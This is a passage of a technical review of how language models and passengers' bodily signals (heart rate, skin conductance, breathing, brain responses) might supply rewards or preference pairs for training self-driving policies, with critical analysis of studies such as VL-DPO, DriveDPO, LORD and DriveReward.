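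The paper shows three demonstrations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, none of which uses a bodily signal. The model generates a decision to overtake as a human driver might, instructions for backing the car away from a building after a collision, and advice to a human driver to stay behind a slow car. The paper reports no measure of accuracy and leaves recruiting participants to future work. The group does not appear to have published a follow-up.

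### From a pulse to a preference

In the paper's example, a jump in heart rate counts as disapproval of the manoeuvre. Suppose a volunteer is riding in a simulated car that pulls out round the parked van at 8 m/s. Their heart rate averaged 72 beats per minute over the previous ten seconds, and three seconds after the car pulls out it is 81. A working system would need four steps to turn these numbers into a preference pair, and the paper specifies none of them.

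The system has to match each reaction to the event that caused it. Between two heart-rate readings, the car travels 8 metres and its log gains 60 entries. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that a skin response generally arises one to five seconds after the event that caused it. At this speed, the car has travelled 8 to 40 metres by then. A planned trajectory is hardly longer than that, so the reaction to one plan may arrive while the car is following the next and be attributed to the wrong plan.

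Whether nine extra beats is a large rise depends on how much this person's heart rate normally varies. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, therefore convert each reading into a z-score, which is how many standard deviations it lies from the person's average over that stretch of the drive. If the passenger's standard deviation is 3 beats, the reading of 81 has a z-score of (81 − 72) / 3 = 3, a large jump. If it is 9 beats, the z-score is only 1. The average can also drift. In their study, skin conductance climbed steadily whatever the car did, probably because the participants were getting warm, and the team had to subtract the trend. Without that correction, a manoeuvre late in the drive would get a worse score than an identical one at the start.

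The third step is to attribute each reaction to a cause, which can't be determined from the signal alone. In the Rutgers set-up, the volunteers are themselves driving or walking, so a jump in heart rate may have more to do with their own steering than with the automated car.

A preference pair also needs a second trajectory, but the passenger experienced only one. The car went round the van, and waiting behind it might have irritated the passenger enough to raise their pulse too. A simulator can replay the same street with the other plan, although the van will no longer be a surprise. On a real road, the system would have to assume that some untried plan was better, or use the reaction as a score instead of forming pairs.

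### Which way the heart moves

The Rutgers example also assumes that discomfort makes the heart beat faster, but Beggiato and colleagues found that it beat more slowly. Their 40 participants, aged 25 to 84, sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 100 km/h towards a truck travelling at 80 km/h. The car braked only when it was 9 metres from the truck, and came within 4.2 metres of it. Participants pressed a lever for as long as they felt uncomfortable, which they did in 208 of the 240 approaches. Their heart rate fell as the discomfort began, stayed low until about five seconds after it ended, and then returned to roughly its earlier level. The team suggests that this happened because the heart slows when the body prepares to act.

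A language model that applied the Rutgers rule to these recordings would get the labels backwards. It would find no disapproval while the car was closing in on the truck, but might find disapproval several seconds later, when the car had dropped back and the passenger's pulse was recovering.

This is only one situation, and stress does raise heart rate in many others. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stressors raised heart rate by 0.47 standard deviations in manual driving. An effect of that size is useful for comparing groups of people but weak for labelling single events. Suppose one reading comes from a stressful event and another from a calm one, and both kinds of reading follow bell curves of equal width. Picking the higher reading would then identify the stressful event about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. In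 automated driving the effect was 0.09 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 53%, and was not statistically significant. But only three studies covered automated driving, and the difference from manual driving wasn't significant either, so it is unclear whether passengers' heart rates react less.

Newer heart-rate results are no more encouraging. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports 88 to 91 beats per minute in a high-risk condition and 84 to 86 in a low-risk one during part of an automated ride. Later, on a straight but busy road, the low-risk group had the higher heart rate, possibly because the high-risk group had got used to a car that drove without errors. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested ten passengers in a real automated car in city traffic. They found no significant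 correlation between heartbeat and either the passengers' feelings or the vehicle data, and dropped the measure. Their test was weak, because it had only ten passengers, who did not rate their feelings during the ride.

### Skin, face and breath

Skin conductance has a somewhat better record. Van Elburg and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator that replayed a calm and a more dynamic style of automated driving, with and without a pedestrian crossing. Participants turned a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable) while electrodes on their fingertips measured skin conductance. A neural network predicted the knob's position from the preceding five seconds of data.

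| Input to the network | Average error, in points | Predictions close enough to count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle acceleration | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

A prediction counted as correct if it was within 1 point in the middle of the scale, widening to 2 points at the ends. Skin conductance alone predicted less accurately than the car's motion alone. Adding skin conductance to the motion data improved one measure by 2.2 percentage points and slightly worsened the other. The comparison favors the motion data, because everyone experienced the same replayed rides and the network had been trained on almost identical motion. In a separate test, a classifier given only the timing and size of the largest skin response in each run distinguished the dynamic style from the calm one 74.3% of the time.

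Skin conductance readings depend on where the sensor is worn. Beggiato and colleagues used a wristband and found almost no change in skin conductance during discomfort. They point out that the outer wrist is less sensitive than the fingers and that hand movements shifted the readings. Volunteers who steer a simulated car, as in the Rutgers plan, will move their hands most during the manoeuvres the system is meant to evaluate.

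Facial expressions were even more misleading. Van Elburg and colleagues ran emotion-recognition software on 24 participants in the least comfortable condition, the dynamic style with the pedestrian. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, which may have been relief. A language model that took those smiles for approval would give a favorable score to the ride that participants disliked most.

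Schneider and colleagues had more success with breathing. In their final study, 32 passengers wore a breathing belt on a city route, and the team marked where each person's ten fastest breathing rates occurred. Six of them had a peak at the same spot, where the car changed lanes and came closer than usual to the kerb. Self-reported reactions clustered shortly after the breathing peaks did, so the passengers' bodies seem to have reacted before they reported anything.

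The other clusters were all at junctions, but peaks at random times would also cluster there, because cars spend longer at junctions. The team counted peaks in 25-metre blocks of road. A car crosses a block in 1.8 seconds at 50 km/h but may spend 30 seconds in one at a red light, so random peaks would be about 17 times as common in that block. Taking each person's ten fastest breathing rates would also give ten peaks for a passenger who was comfortable throughout.

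### Arousal without a reason

There is still a serious case for using bodily signals, because they arrive continuously and nobody has to interrupt the ride with a question that might change how the passenger feels. Comfort also depends on more than the car's motion. In van Elburg's experiment, the drop in comfort under the dynamic style was twice as large when the pedestrian was present. The car braked in exactly the same way with and without her, so a reward based on acceleration would score the two rides equally.

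These signals mostly measure arousal, meaning how activated a person is, and give little indication of whether the feeling is good or bad. Van Elburg and colleagues note that skin conductance responds similarly to feeling unsafe, to workload and to motion sickness. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* uses skin conductance, heart rate and breathing to measure motion sickness in car passengers, the same three signals that other teams use for discomfort. *Multimodal characterization of male drivers' affect-relevant and workload-related responses* reports that entering a tunnel can raise a driver's heart rate sharply because what they see changes suddenly.

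These confounds cause different errors. A reaction to the tunnel is unrelated to how well the car is driving. Motion sickness may well reflect bad driving, but over the last ten minutes of cornering and braking, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the latest manoeuvre. Mislabelling excitement would turn approval into disapproval. This may be less of a problem in ordinary traffic, where the passengers in Schneider's final study rated hardly any events as positive. A strong reaction there is more likely to be bad than good. But a model that labels such a reaction as disapproval for that reason is relying on general knowledge about car journeys, because the trace would look much the same either way.

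### A policy trained on brain responses

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on a bodily signal, without a language model. They recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp while volunteers drove behind a simulated car that braked without warning. They kept data from 20 of the 32 recruits because the others got motion sick or didn't engage with the task. The team looked for a peak in brain activity 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. They trained a small network to predict from images of the scene whether the peak would be strong or weak. The network was right 82% of the time on evenly split data.

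During reinforcement learning, the policy loses reward in proportion to the predicted chance of a strong peak. The network predicts the reaction from images, so nobody has to wear electrodes after the data are collected, and the car can act without a heart-rate reading. The table gives average driving scores out of 100.

| Reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 16 | 45 |
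| With a reward model from 2,000 human comparisons | 66 | 49 |
| With predicted brain responses | 79 | 57 |

Three people spent about ten hours making the comparisons. The brain-based method's lead over the reward model trained on those comparisons is uncertain, because the emergency-braking scores have spreads of 31 and 39 points over only five training runs. Its gain over basic reinforcement learning is much larger, but it's hard to tell how much of that came from the brain data. A strong peak in the brain response tends to follow sudden braking ahead, and none of the other methods tested replaced the brain-response predictor with an ordinary detector of sudden braking.

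The penalty also depends only on the scene, not on what the car does in it. A car trained with it can learn to avoid demanding situations, for instance by keeping its distance, but the penalty doesn't measure whether anyone approved of how the car braked.

### What a language model would have to add

A language model would most plausibly be used to work out what caused a bodily reaction. Given the pulse, the camera view and a transcript of what people in the car were saying, it might identify that the passenger was laughing at a joke when their heart rate rose. Schneider and colleagues had reason to want such transcripts, because some of the breathing peaks in an earlier study may have come from passengers chatting with the safety operator. The transcripts also need checking. Those from a 2022 speech-recognition model contained made-up text for more than half of the passengers, while those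 from a 2026 model repeated some words but contained nothing made up.

Researchers already apply language models to bodily signals, largely in medicine. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026) cites work on heart and brain recordings and wearable data, and *An LLM-Powered Agent for Physiological Data Analysis* (2025) uses a language model to estimate heart rate from an optical pulse signal. Researchers can check a heart rate estimate against a second sensor, but to check whether a passenger disapproved of a manoeuvre, they need to know what the passenger felt at the time.

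*TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset from simulated automated rides, could be used for such a check. It pairs heart rate, measured once a second, with a continuous discomfort rating that participants gave by pressing a lever. A researcher could give a language model the driving log and the heart-rate trace, ask when the passenger was uncomfortable, and compare its answers with the lever ratings. The researcher would also have to repeat the test with the driving log alone. If the answers are just as accurate without the heart rate, the labels come from the model's assessment of the driving rather than from the passenger's bodily reactions.

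## Having a model choose the best of several trajectories

In *VL-DPO*, published in May 2026 by Xu and colleagues at Waymo and Carnegie Mellon University, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the best of 12 candidate trajectories for each scene. The team then trained a driving policy on those choices. Gemini received no human reactions or ratings, so its choices take the place of a rater's opinion.

### From 12 candidates to one choice

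The policy is a separate model based on MotionLM. Its inputs are a map of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the recent movements of nearby road users. It builds a trajectory as a series of small steps, each chosen from a fixed list of possible changes in position. Because it gives every step a probability, it can calculate the probability of a whole trajectory, which the training method requires. The team first trained it to predict the movements of eight road users at once, the car and its seven nearest neighbours. They then narrowed the task to the car alone, because Gemini had access only to that car's camera images.

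Gemini can't read the policy's inputs directly. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, had given this as a reason why feedback from AI models, by then common in training chatbots, didn't carry over to driving. Driving models take incompatible kinds of input, and no good open model accepted them all. Xu and colleagues get round the problem by giving Gemini the camera views, top-down drawings and line of text described earlier. The prompt then takes Gemini through seven steps:

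1. describe the road, the weather and the time of day
2. identify the important objects and where they are relative to the car
3. work out how those objects affect each other
4. predict what each moving object will do, using a fixed list of actions
5. name the risks to the car and explain them
6. recommend an action for the car, again from a fixed list
7. pick one of the 12 drawings by its number

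In the paper's construction-zone example, Gemini identified a white SUV hemmed in by traffic cones and predicted that the SUV would move very slowly. It listed the narrowing lane and the workers among the risks, and recommended keeping the same speed. The example leaves out the last step, so readers can't see how the choice of trajectory followed from the earlier ones.

The default list of manoeuvres in the sixth step doesn't suit the parked van. Its eleven options include a left lane change and lane following, but none for moving partly out of the lane to pass something. Gemini would have to describe Plan A as lane following, or as a lane change into oncoming traffic. Since the seventh step draws on everything Gemini wrote in the first six, a poor fit at step six might push the choice towards Plan B. Xu and colleagues don't test for this, or check whether Gemini picks the same trajectory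 when the drawings swap places.

### What training does with a pair

The chosen trajectory forms a pair with each of the 11 others, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

where w is the chosen trajectory and l the rejected one, π is the probability under the policy in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model.

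The formula follows from the ideal policy under the usual reinforcement learning objective. That policy multiplies each plan's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. Solving for the reward r gives β · log(π/π₀) plus a term for the rescaling. That term is the same for every plan in a scene, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. DPO needs no reward model because only probabilities remain, and the policy can calculate those itself.

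Suppose Gemini prefers going round the van to waiting, and β is 1. Before training, the policy and its frozen copy agree, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the probability of going round has risen by half and the probability of waiting has halved:

log 1.5 − log 0.5 = 0.405 + 0.693 = 1.099

σ(1.099) = 0.75

loss = −log 0.75 = 0.288

Xu and colleagues don't say which β they used, which strongly affects how far training changes the policy. At β = 0.1, the value in *DriveDPO*, the same change in the policy lowers the loss only to 0.640. To reach 0.288, the probability of going round relative to waiting would have to grow by a factor of 59,049 instead of three, so training with a small β keeps changing the policy long after training with a large one would have stopped.

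The loss also depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the probability of going round halves and the probability of waiting falls to a sixth, the loss is again 0.288, even though both plans have become less likely and the lost probability has gone to other trajectories. A policy can therefore achieve a low loss while driving in ways that Gemini never assessed.

The 11 pairs treat every rejected trajectory alike. Xu and colleagues average the loss over the pairs, so at the start of training it pushes the chosen trajectory up and pushes each of the others down one eleventh as strongly. If three of the 12 candidates go round the van sensibly, Gemini has to reject two of them, and training initially pushes those two down as strongly as it does a candidate that clips the van.

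### How good the choices are

Before any preference training, a candidate taken at random from the 12 has an average rater feedback score (RFS) of 7.08. The policy's most likely trajectory scores 7.23, and Gemini's choice scores 0.96% higher, at 7.30. Always taking the candidate in the middle of the 12, without looking at the scene, would score 7.29, almost the same as Gemini's choice.

Gemini's choices look better on average displacement error, here the average distance from the trajectory that raters scored highest, which falls from 3.19 metres for the most likely trajectory to 2.95 metres. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in RFS to how the score works, since a plan already inside a rated trajectory's trust region gains nothing by moving closer. That is probably part of the explanation, but switching from a plan near a badly rated trajectory to one near a well-rated trajectory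 would raise the RFS, and those are the choices a substitute for a human rater most needs to get right.

How much better Gemini could have done depends on the candidates, and the paper doesn't give the score of the best one in each scene. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for four other driving models on the same dataset, by drawing up to 128 trajectories per scene and using the human ratings to pick the best. All four still scored below 8.13, the score of the path recorded in the log. A model that learned from one path per scene tends to produce small variations on that path, and if all 12 candidates wait behind the van, the judge can't pick one that goes round it.

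Lu and colleagues get more varied candidates by having their model generate trajectories for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. The best of about eight samples then matched the recorded path's score, and the best of 128 reached 9.14. With candidates like these, a judge's choice would matter much more, for better or worse.

The table shows Xu and colleagues' results from training the policy. Imitation here means copying the trajectory that human raters scored highest in each scene.

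| Training | RFS | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on Gemini's pairs alone raised the RFS by 2% and the displacement error by 22%. The policy may have shifted probability to trajectories outside the pairs, which the DPO loss allows, but the team didn't investigate the cause.

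The paper's main claim is an 11.94% rise in RFS, from 7.29 to 8.16. Nearly two thirds of that rise came from imitating the trajectories that people rated highest, before Gemini's pairs were used. The best policy therefore relied heavily on human ratings, even though Gemini labelled its pairs without human help. The claimed 10.01% drop in displacement error is also a little generous. It uses a starting error of 3.19 metres from one table, but another table gives 3.11 metres for the same model, which would make the drop 7.6%.

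Even so, adding Gemini's pairs to imitation raised the RFS by 0.32 points, which is the best evidence that the pairs are useful. Human raters supplied the test scores, and Gemini saw none of them, so the policy couldn't have gained simply by learning the scoring rule. In the paper's illustrated scene, where a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing, the policy trained on Gemini's pairs moves on more efficiently while the others hold back.

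The team also tried giving the policy Gemini's recommended manoeuvre from step six as an extra input. Combined with imitation, this achieved an RFS of 8.06 and a displacement error of 2.72 metres, better than the pairs on one measure and worse on the other. But the car would need Gemini's advice while driving, whereas the pairs require Gemini only before training.

### Eleven pairs against three

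The most surprising result is that Gemini's pairs produced a higher RFS than human pairs, 8.16 versus 8.01. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini gives a richer signal about what to avoid because it provides 11 systematic comparisons per scene, while the human ratings provide three and can be noisy.

The human pairs did better on the other measure, with a displacement error of 2.67 metres against 2.88. Both measures come from the same human ratings, so the results don't clearly show which set of pairs brings the policy closer to what raters wanted.

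Counting pairs also makes Gemini's contribution look larger than it is. All 11 pairs come from a single choice, which leaves the rejected trajectories unranked. A human who scores three trajectories ranks all three and shows how far apart they are, although DPO ignores the distances. Human ratings can also be used to score more than three trajectories. Lu and colleagues used RFS to score 16 new ones per scene from the same kind of ratings, which would be enough for 120 pairs. They used the scores directly as rewards, and their policy's RFS rose from 7.70 to 8.21 on 100 scenes held out from training. But these scores have the same weaknesses as RFS. Because RFS checks a plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, a path can wander in between, and Lu and colleagues added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds to discourage this.

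The two sets of pairs also differ in their trajectories, since Gemini compared the policy's own candidates and the raters had scored trajectories from another source. The trajectory that raters scored highest wins two of the three human pairs, and the policy had already learned to copy it through imitation. Tian and Goel met a similar problem when they trained on pairs in which recorded human driving always won. The policy already gave that driving a high probability, and training raised it further but barely changed how the policy ranked its own samples. The human pairs in *VL-DPO* differ in that their losers also came from the rated set, but they may have added little for the same reason.

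The 0.15-point difference could also be due to chance. The test set has 479 scenes, and the paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across scenes, each average would have a standard error of about 0.09. Chance could then plausibly produce a difference of 0.15, though less easily than if the two policies had driven different scenes. A second training run might also change the scores.

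A fairer comparison would have people choose from the same 12 drawings as Gemini. A simpler test would replace Gemini's choice with the middle candidate, which had almost the same RFS. If pairs made with the middle candidate improved the policy as much, Gemini's seven steps of reasoning would have contributed nothing. Xu and colleagues report neither test. Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat their work because Xu, Lin and colleagues, who built the dataset, released human ratings only for its validation scenes. Anyone else has to divide that small set between training and testing, as Lu and colleagues did.

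No later study appears to have compared human-made and model-made pairs for training a driving policy. Song and colleagues train a VLM to choose between two trajectories in *DriveCritic*, and Sun and colleagues test their own VLM on the same task in *DriveJudge*, but both teams use the VLM to grade driving rather than to train a policy.

### Pairs without a language model

Researchers can also make pairs automatically from recorded driving and written rules. Shang and colleagues do this in *DriveDPO*, whose policy chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories. They first train the policy towards a target that combines similarity to the human driver with the rule-based PDMS. With their settings, each trajectory's share of the target is proportional to

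PDMS × e^(−0.1·d)

where d is its distance from the recorded path, added up over eight points in the next four seconds by the usual square-root rule. In the van example, PDMS gives 1.0 to going round and 0.875 to waiting. If both plans hold a steady speed, they end up 9 metres apart, which makes d about 16. Leaving aside all other trajectories, going round gets 85% of the target if the recorded driver went round, and 19% if the driver waited. Here the human record determines the preference between the two plans, much as it did in the filtered version of EPDMS.

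The second stage is DPO with β = 0.1. For each scene, Shang and colleagues draw 1,024 samples from the policy and take the one with the highest target value as the winner. The loser is the sample closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. They don't use the sample with the lowest target value because it is often a trajectory nobody would consider. In the van scene, the loser could be a path that looks almost exactly like the driver's but scrapes the van.

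| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| First stage only | 88.8 |
| DPO, lowest-scoring sample as loser | 89.3 |
| DPO, unsafe sample closest to the winner as loser | 89.7 |
| DPO, unsafe sample closest to the human path as loser | 90.0 |

The harder pairs increased the gain from DPO from 0.5 to 1.2 points. This suggests *VL-DPO* might also do better with a few carefully chosen losers than with all 11. But the method does little to help the model choose between acceptable plans. Going round the van and waiting both score well above 0.3, so neither can be the loser.

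The gain is also easier to achieve than the one in *VL-DPO*, because PDMS both labels the pairs and grades the result. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula can't capture every risk and that few researchers have access to the simulator their method needs. They call for methods that find preferences in recorded driving without hand-labelled positions of other road users.

Tian and Goel train a model that simulates whole traffic scenes with up to 128 road users. For each scene, they draw 64 simulations and rank them by similarity to what people did in the recorded driving. They then form 16 pairs, each with a winner from the 16 most similar simulations and a loser from the 16 least similar.

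The similarity measure compares five weighted features of each moment rather than positions: whether there is a collision (weight 10), distance to the road's edge (5), distance to other road users (2), how hard the driver steers or brakes (1), and speed (1). For each road user, optimal transport then matches the moments of the simulation with those of the recording so that the total difference is smallest. A car that passes the van with the right gap, but a second later than the human did, can still count as similar, although it may be 7 metres from where the human was at the same moment.

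This raised the model's realism score from 0.721 to 0.739. The benchmark bases this score on how probable the model's simulations make the real events. Ranking by ordinary distance lowered the score to 0.714. Training the model to copy the best simulations, without using the rejected ones, gave only 0.723, partly because it also made the rejected ones more likely. Using only the progress features or only the comfort features made the model less realistic than it was at the start. The method needs no new human labels, but it depends on an engineer's judgment of which aspects of driving matter.

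Pairs that compared human driving with the model's own performed worse, at 0.720. To understand why, Tian and Goel trained a separate classifier to tell the two apart, and it relied heavily on smoothness. It gave a fairly human-like but zigzagging simulation a 19% chance of being preferred, and a smooth simulation in which vehicles got stuck on the road an 88% chance. In *VL-DPO*, both trajectories in every pair come from the same policy, so the pairs don't have this difference in smoothness between human and model driving.

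The number of pairs also mattered. Training with one pair for every two scenes made the policy worse, but training with more pairs improved it. This supports the possibility that Gemini's 11 pairs worked better than the three human ones partly because there were more of them, although Tian and Goel's pairs each compared a different winner with a different loser.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, argue that methods like *DriveDPO* ignore useful trajectories because they learn from only one winner and one loser. Their system instead scores each candidate by rules and similarity to the human path, then sorts the candidates into desirable, undesirable and in between. Training makes the desirable ones more likely and the undesirable ones less likely, with the middle group as the reference point.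 Going round the van and waiting could both be desirable, which isn't possible when a model picks a single trajectory from 12. But the system sorts only the quarter of candidates closest to the human path, so if the recorded driver waited, going round may never get a label. A VLM could sort trajectories without that restriction by marking each of the 12 drawings as acceptable or not.

### What the model saves

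Tian and Goel timed human annotators, which gives an idea of how much work Gemini saves. Five people ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations and needed 42 seconds per pair when a scene had 80 moving road users. Ranking all the pairs in the study would have taken one person about 633 days.

With a single road user, they needed only 0.7 seconds. The task in *VL-DPO* is closer to this, since only the car's own trajectory differs between the drawings, though a careful choice would take much longer. At two minutes per scene, one person could choose the best of 12 trajectories for all 2,037 training scenes in 68 hours, less than two working weeks. Gemini therefore saves a modest amount of work on a dataset of this size, but a million scenes would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work. Human choices from the same 12 drawings would have shown whether Gemini's labels were as good.

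## Having a model score a single trajectory or action

A model can score each trajectory or action individually instead of picking the best of 12 trajectories. Reinforcement learning can use that score directly as the reward, without preference pairs or a second model trained on them. How well this works depends partly on whether a given score means the same thing in every scene.

Suppose a model gives 0.7 for going round a parked van, 0.6 for waiting behind it, and 0.9 for any careful driving on an empty street. GRPO compares plans within one scene, so the 0.9 doesn't affect what the car does at the van. But in many simulators the car receives a reward at every step, and training maximises the total over a whole drive. A car that can choose its route would then get a higher total by avoiding streets with parked vans, even though the model ranked the plans correctly on every street. Longer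 drives also get higher totals if every score is positive, and if every score is negative, the car can raise its total by ending the drive early, even by crashing.

### A reward for agreeing with GPT-3.5

In an early version of the method, the car earned a reward for choosing the same action as GPT-3.5. *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy in Highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. At each step, a program describes the scene in text, including the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles, the car's last action, and whether each lane change would be safe. GPT-3.5 replies with one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The policy gets 1 if it chose the same action and 0 if it didn't. Training adds this reward to separate rewards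 for safety and efficiency.

An action that matches GPT-3.5's choice earns 1 in every situation, so the scale is consistent but very coarse. If GPT-3.5 would go round the van, braking behind it and accelerating into it both earn 0, and only the separate safety reward distinguishes them.

Zhou and colleagues used no human driving data or human ratings for this reward. People contributed only through the prompt, which contains written driving rules and a user's instruction about style. In the paper's example, the description calls a lane change to either side safe. The agent told to put efficiency first considers moving right, while the one told to put safety first considers slowing down. The reward for the same situation therefore depends on the style instruction. After training, the aggressive policy sped up in 84% of its actions and the conservative one in under 1%.

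The example also shows how much GPT-3.5 depends on the program that writes the description, since it has no image to check the description against. The car is in the middle lane, about 20 metres behind another vehicle, but the safety check for its own lane seems to refer to a vehicle in the lane to the left.

After training, the policy chose the same action as GPT-3.5 about half the time, compared with 20% for a policy that picks among the five actions at random. It is less clear whether this improved the driving. Adding GPT-3.5's reward to the safety and efficiency rewards raised the speed score from 0.55 to 0.75 and left the collision score unchanged at −0.12, where 0 is best. Adding it to the safety reward alone made the collision score slightly worse, from −0.05 to −0.08. The paper calls the result human-like but doesn't compare the policy with human driving.

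### Distance from a described crash

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, a project at the German engineering company Bosch, removed the step in which a model chooses an action. They used models that turn a scene and a sentence into lists of numbers, called embeddings. One of these is CLIP, whose training on captioned images places a picture close to the words that describe it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. The reward at each step is

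r = 1 − similarity(scene, "a collision is happening")

The team argues for describing a crash because there are endless ways to drive safely, so "drive safely" doesn't correspond to any particular picture, whereas a collision does. They tried representing the scene as a single image, a video of the last 30 frames, and text. For the text, ordinary code calculates the time to collision and writes a sentence such as "A collision will be happening in 3 seconds", so most of the danger is assessed before the language model is involved. For the images, the team had to replace the simulator's coloured rectangles with pictures of cars and change the sentence to "White car collides with a blue car." Like Zhou and colleagues, they used no human driving data or ratings for the reward.

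The policies trained in moderate traffic on four lanes. The table shows how many of 17 test runs each policy completed 30 steps in without a collision. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reward | Training traffic | Denser | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount for every step survived | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Distance from a crash, image | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Distance from a crash, video | 17 | 15 | 14 |
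| Distance from a crash, text | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Similarity to safe driving, image | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Similarity to safe driving, video | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Similarity to safe driving, text | 17 | 13 | 4 |

Describing a crash worked clearly better than describing safe driving. But the constant reward in the first row, which uses no language model, does nearly as well as the image and text versions. Only the video version is well ahead, by five runs in the densest traffic, but two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in seven. The crash-based rewards did make the car drive a little faster without more collisions. The image version covered 694 metres in the training traffic, compared with 610 for the constant reward.

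The comparison between the two sentences also has a problem of scale. If the similarity is about 0.25 in both cases, the crash-based reward is about 0.75 per step and the safety-based reward about 0.25, so surviving another step earns three times as much with the crash-based reward. Some of that reward's advantage may come from this difference rather than from the wording. Adding 0.5 to every safety-based reward would test this.

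A reward that is positive whenever the car isn't crashing also gives the car a reason to do nothing. Stopping was apparently not an option in Highway-env, where even the car that earned a constant reward for surviving covered hundreds of metres, but CARLA allows it. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained *LORD* in CARLA with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles on the road. The retrained car completed none of the test routes and travelled an average of 4.1 metres per attempt. These are a rival team's re-runs, but the explanation is plausible, and a hand-written reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise produced the same behaviour, with an average of 1.5 metres. An attempt ended only after the car had stayed below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds, so a stationary car could collect rewards for a long time.

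*VLM-RL* (2024), by the same group, had already added a positive description to the negative one. Huang and colleagues take half the similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" and subtract half the similarity to a sentence about two cars colliding. The differences are small, so they clip the result to a range such as −0.1 to 0.2 and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled value sets the target speed, so a raw value of 0.05 becomes 0.5 and the target is half the maximum speed. The car loses reward for driving slower or faster than the target. Standing still is therefore no longer the safest way to earn reward unless the scene looks dangerous.

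A larger VLM adds a description of the current risk, but only when a detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal, so a parked van doesn't trigger it. The system calls the VLM only during training, so it adds no delay when the finished car drives. The system completed 57% of the test routes, against 40% for *VLM-RL*. In four simulated towns that it hadn't trained in, it averaged 5.8%, while one hand-written reward averaged 14.3%.

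### Seven scores for every trajectory

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement into seven scores with fixed definitions. The team, from Tsinghua University and the car maker Xiaomi, wanted a reward that works on recordings without hand-labelled positions of other road users. They used these labels to produce the training data, then trained a small VLM to predict the scores from a front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the trajectory.

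Recorded driving contains few bad trajectories, and a model trained only on good driving can't learn to recognise a bad plan. The team therefore collected three kinds of candidates for each scene: the path the human drove, other paths from a stored collection that fit the car's current motion, and plans generated by driving models. The generated plans make the training data more like what the reward model will later score.

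Five of the scores are the PDMS terms for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort, which the NAVSIM rules compute without a language model. The sixth, command following, is 1 if the sideways distance between the candidate's endpoint and the human's is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Unlike PDMS, this score penalises a plan that drives safely past the exit it was supposed to take.

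The seventh score, legality, comes from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a VLM from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters. It gives 0 if the trajectory runs a red light, 0.5 if it crosses a solid line, and 1 if it does neither. To help the model, the team draws the trajectory on the camera image and marks any collisions or departures from the road that the rule-based checks detected. The prompt also includes the other scores, and Qwen3.5 writes an explanation of them.

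The human record therefore supplies only the reference for command following and some of the candidates, and no person judged whether a trajectory was good. The legality score comes from the model's own judgment, which is narrower than Gemini's choice among 12 trajectories because the team told Qwen3.5 which two offences to look for. *DriveJudge* instead lets its VLM select which rules apply.

In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The small model here has 1 billion parameters and learns from Qwen3.5's explanations and legality scores together with the rule-based scores. It receives the original image without the markings, so it has to infer where a trajectory would hit something. It writes its reasoning before the scores. Leaving out the reasoning cut its accuracy on collisions from 80.6% to 71.3% and nearly doubled its average error on progress. A first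 stage of training on 800,000 general driving questions made almost no difference.

This shows that the reasoning helps, but not that it explains the scores, because the small model learned from explanations that Qwen3.5 wrote after seeing the rule-based scores.

### What the benchmark measures

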